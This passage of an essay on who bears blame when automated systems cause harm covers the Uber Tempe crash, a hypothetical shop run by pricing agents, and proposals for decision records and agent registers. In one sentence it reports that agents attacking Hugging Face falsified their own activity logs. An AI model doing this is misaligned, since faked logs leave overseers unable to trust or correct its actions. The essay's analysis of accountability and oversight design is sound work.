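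The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is an obvious case to test this on. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. A year later, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

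The punishment fits Elish's description, but Vasquez had more control than the term suggests. She had a brake pedal and a view of the road, and watching the road was her job. The NTSB, which investigated the crash, found that she spent about a third of the drive looking down, where her phone was streaming a television programme. Her defence was that she was only listening to the programme and had been looking at work messages. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

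It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a failure to deal with the complacency that automation causes. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. Managers could review recordings of the drivers but rarely did.

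So Vasquez was both at fault and a crumple zone. The criminal blame was divided unfairly, because the only person convicted had made none of the decisions that left one bored human as the car's main protection. Uber did face some consequences, since it settled with members of Herzberg's family, and it later sold its self-driving business.

### The approver and the owner

Until now the shop's owner has reviewed changes personally. Suppose the owner instead hires an assistant to review the 40 changes a day, and allows three minutes for each. One day the assistant approves the £20 kettle. Both had a part in this, but they controlled very different things.

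| Choice | In Tempe | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay attention at that moment | The test driver | The assistant |
| How many people are watching | Uber | The owner |
| How much each of them has to watch | Uber | The owner |
| Which automatic protections are on | Uber | The owner |
| When the system alerts the human | Uber | The owner, through the gate |

An assistant who missed a mistake because they really had only three minutes to review the change has a good excuse, but an owner who gives the same excuse comes close to admitting fault, because the owner set the time limit. The owner could have slowed the agents down, hired a second reviewer or put a firm limit on price cuts. Any of these would have protected the shop every day, while the assistant could at best have caught one mistake. The idea of tracing also requires someone to understand the system well enough to answer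 for it, and an assistant who sees only finished changes rarely will.

The same question arises when a company blames the operator. Amazon called the Kiro outage "user error", but the engineer was probably not the only person whose choices made the outage possible.

An assistant who approves changes without opening them and reports that all is well is still to blame for deceiving the owner. An overloaded approver should at least say so and record which changes they didn't read, though it is easier to demand this of someone who won't lose their job for admitting it.

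Owners can also have excuses. A small shop that buys its agents from a vendor may be unable to inspect the default rules the vendor wrote. If the vendor loosened one of those rules without telling anyone, much of the responsibility moves to the vendor. Competition is a weaker excuse. A shop whose rivals reprice every hour is under pressure to do the same, but the owner still chooses to accept the risk and keeps the profit when it goes well.

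Civil law already leans towards this view. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work. An owner cannot escape liability by blaming the agent either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The AI Act's fines likewise fall on companies and other operators, not on the employee assigned to oversee the system. Criminal law follows this view less reliably, because it is easier to prove that one person was inattentive than that a company's many decisions amounted to a crime.

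### Recording who could have refused

Afterwards it may be hard to establish who controlled what. The log will record the assistant's click, with the time and a name, but probably not the owner's decision, months earlier, to let the agents send 40 changes a day to one person. An investigator who reads only the log will therefore trace the change to the assistant.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a fuller record, written before the decision takes effect. It covers who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. For companies that use AI in their own work, they want it to show who acted on the system's output and who could have overruled it. They are mainly concerned with the largest AI laboratories, but the idea also suits a shop if it is used only for large decisions, since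 nobody could write such a record for 400 changes a day.

The earlier decisions matter most. In Tempe, such a record would have named whoever approved the move from two people to one, and anyone who objected. In the shop, it would cover the gate's rules, the daily volume and the time allowed for review. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that when a system acts faster than people can respond, letting it run is itself a decision to give away control. By that argument, the owner's most important decision is to approve starting the agents.

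They also suggest a register of agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. This would catch agents that keep working after the person who set them up has left, which is a common problem. The system that monitors an agent would log the agent's actions, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified their own activity logs.

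A record can do harm if people expect to be punished for every bad result, because they will then refuse anything risky, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge a decision by whether it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. They also accept that a record makes people answerable, but that people are held to account only if the record can lead to some consequence. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review. The group does not claim to have shown that the measures work.

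A careless record could create a new crumple zone if it named only the person who clicked. For the £20 kettle, a fair record would name at least three parties: the assistant, who could have refused the price; the owner, who could have refused to run the agents at that pace; and whoever was supposed to keep the supplier's costs up to date.
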